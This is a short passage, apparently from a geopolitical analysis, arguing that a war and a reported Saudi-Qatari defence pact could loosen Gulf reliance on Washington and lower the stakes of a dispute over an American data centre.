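The war may also weaken the alliance over time. Borbon and colleagues reported that Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence pact with each other in early December 2026. If Gulf states come to rely more on one another and less on Washington for their security, they will have less to lose in a dispute over an American data centre.
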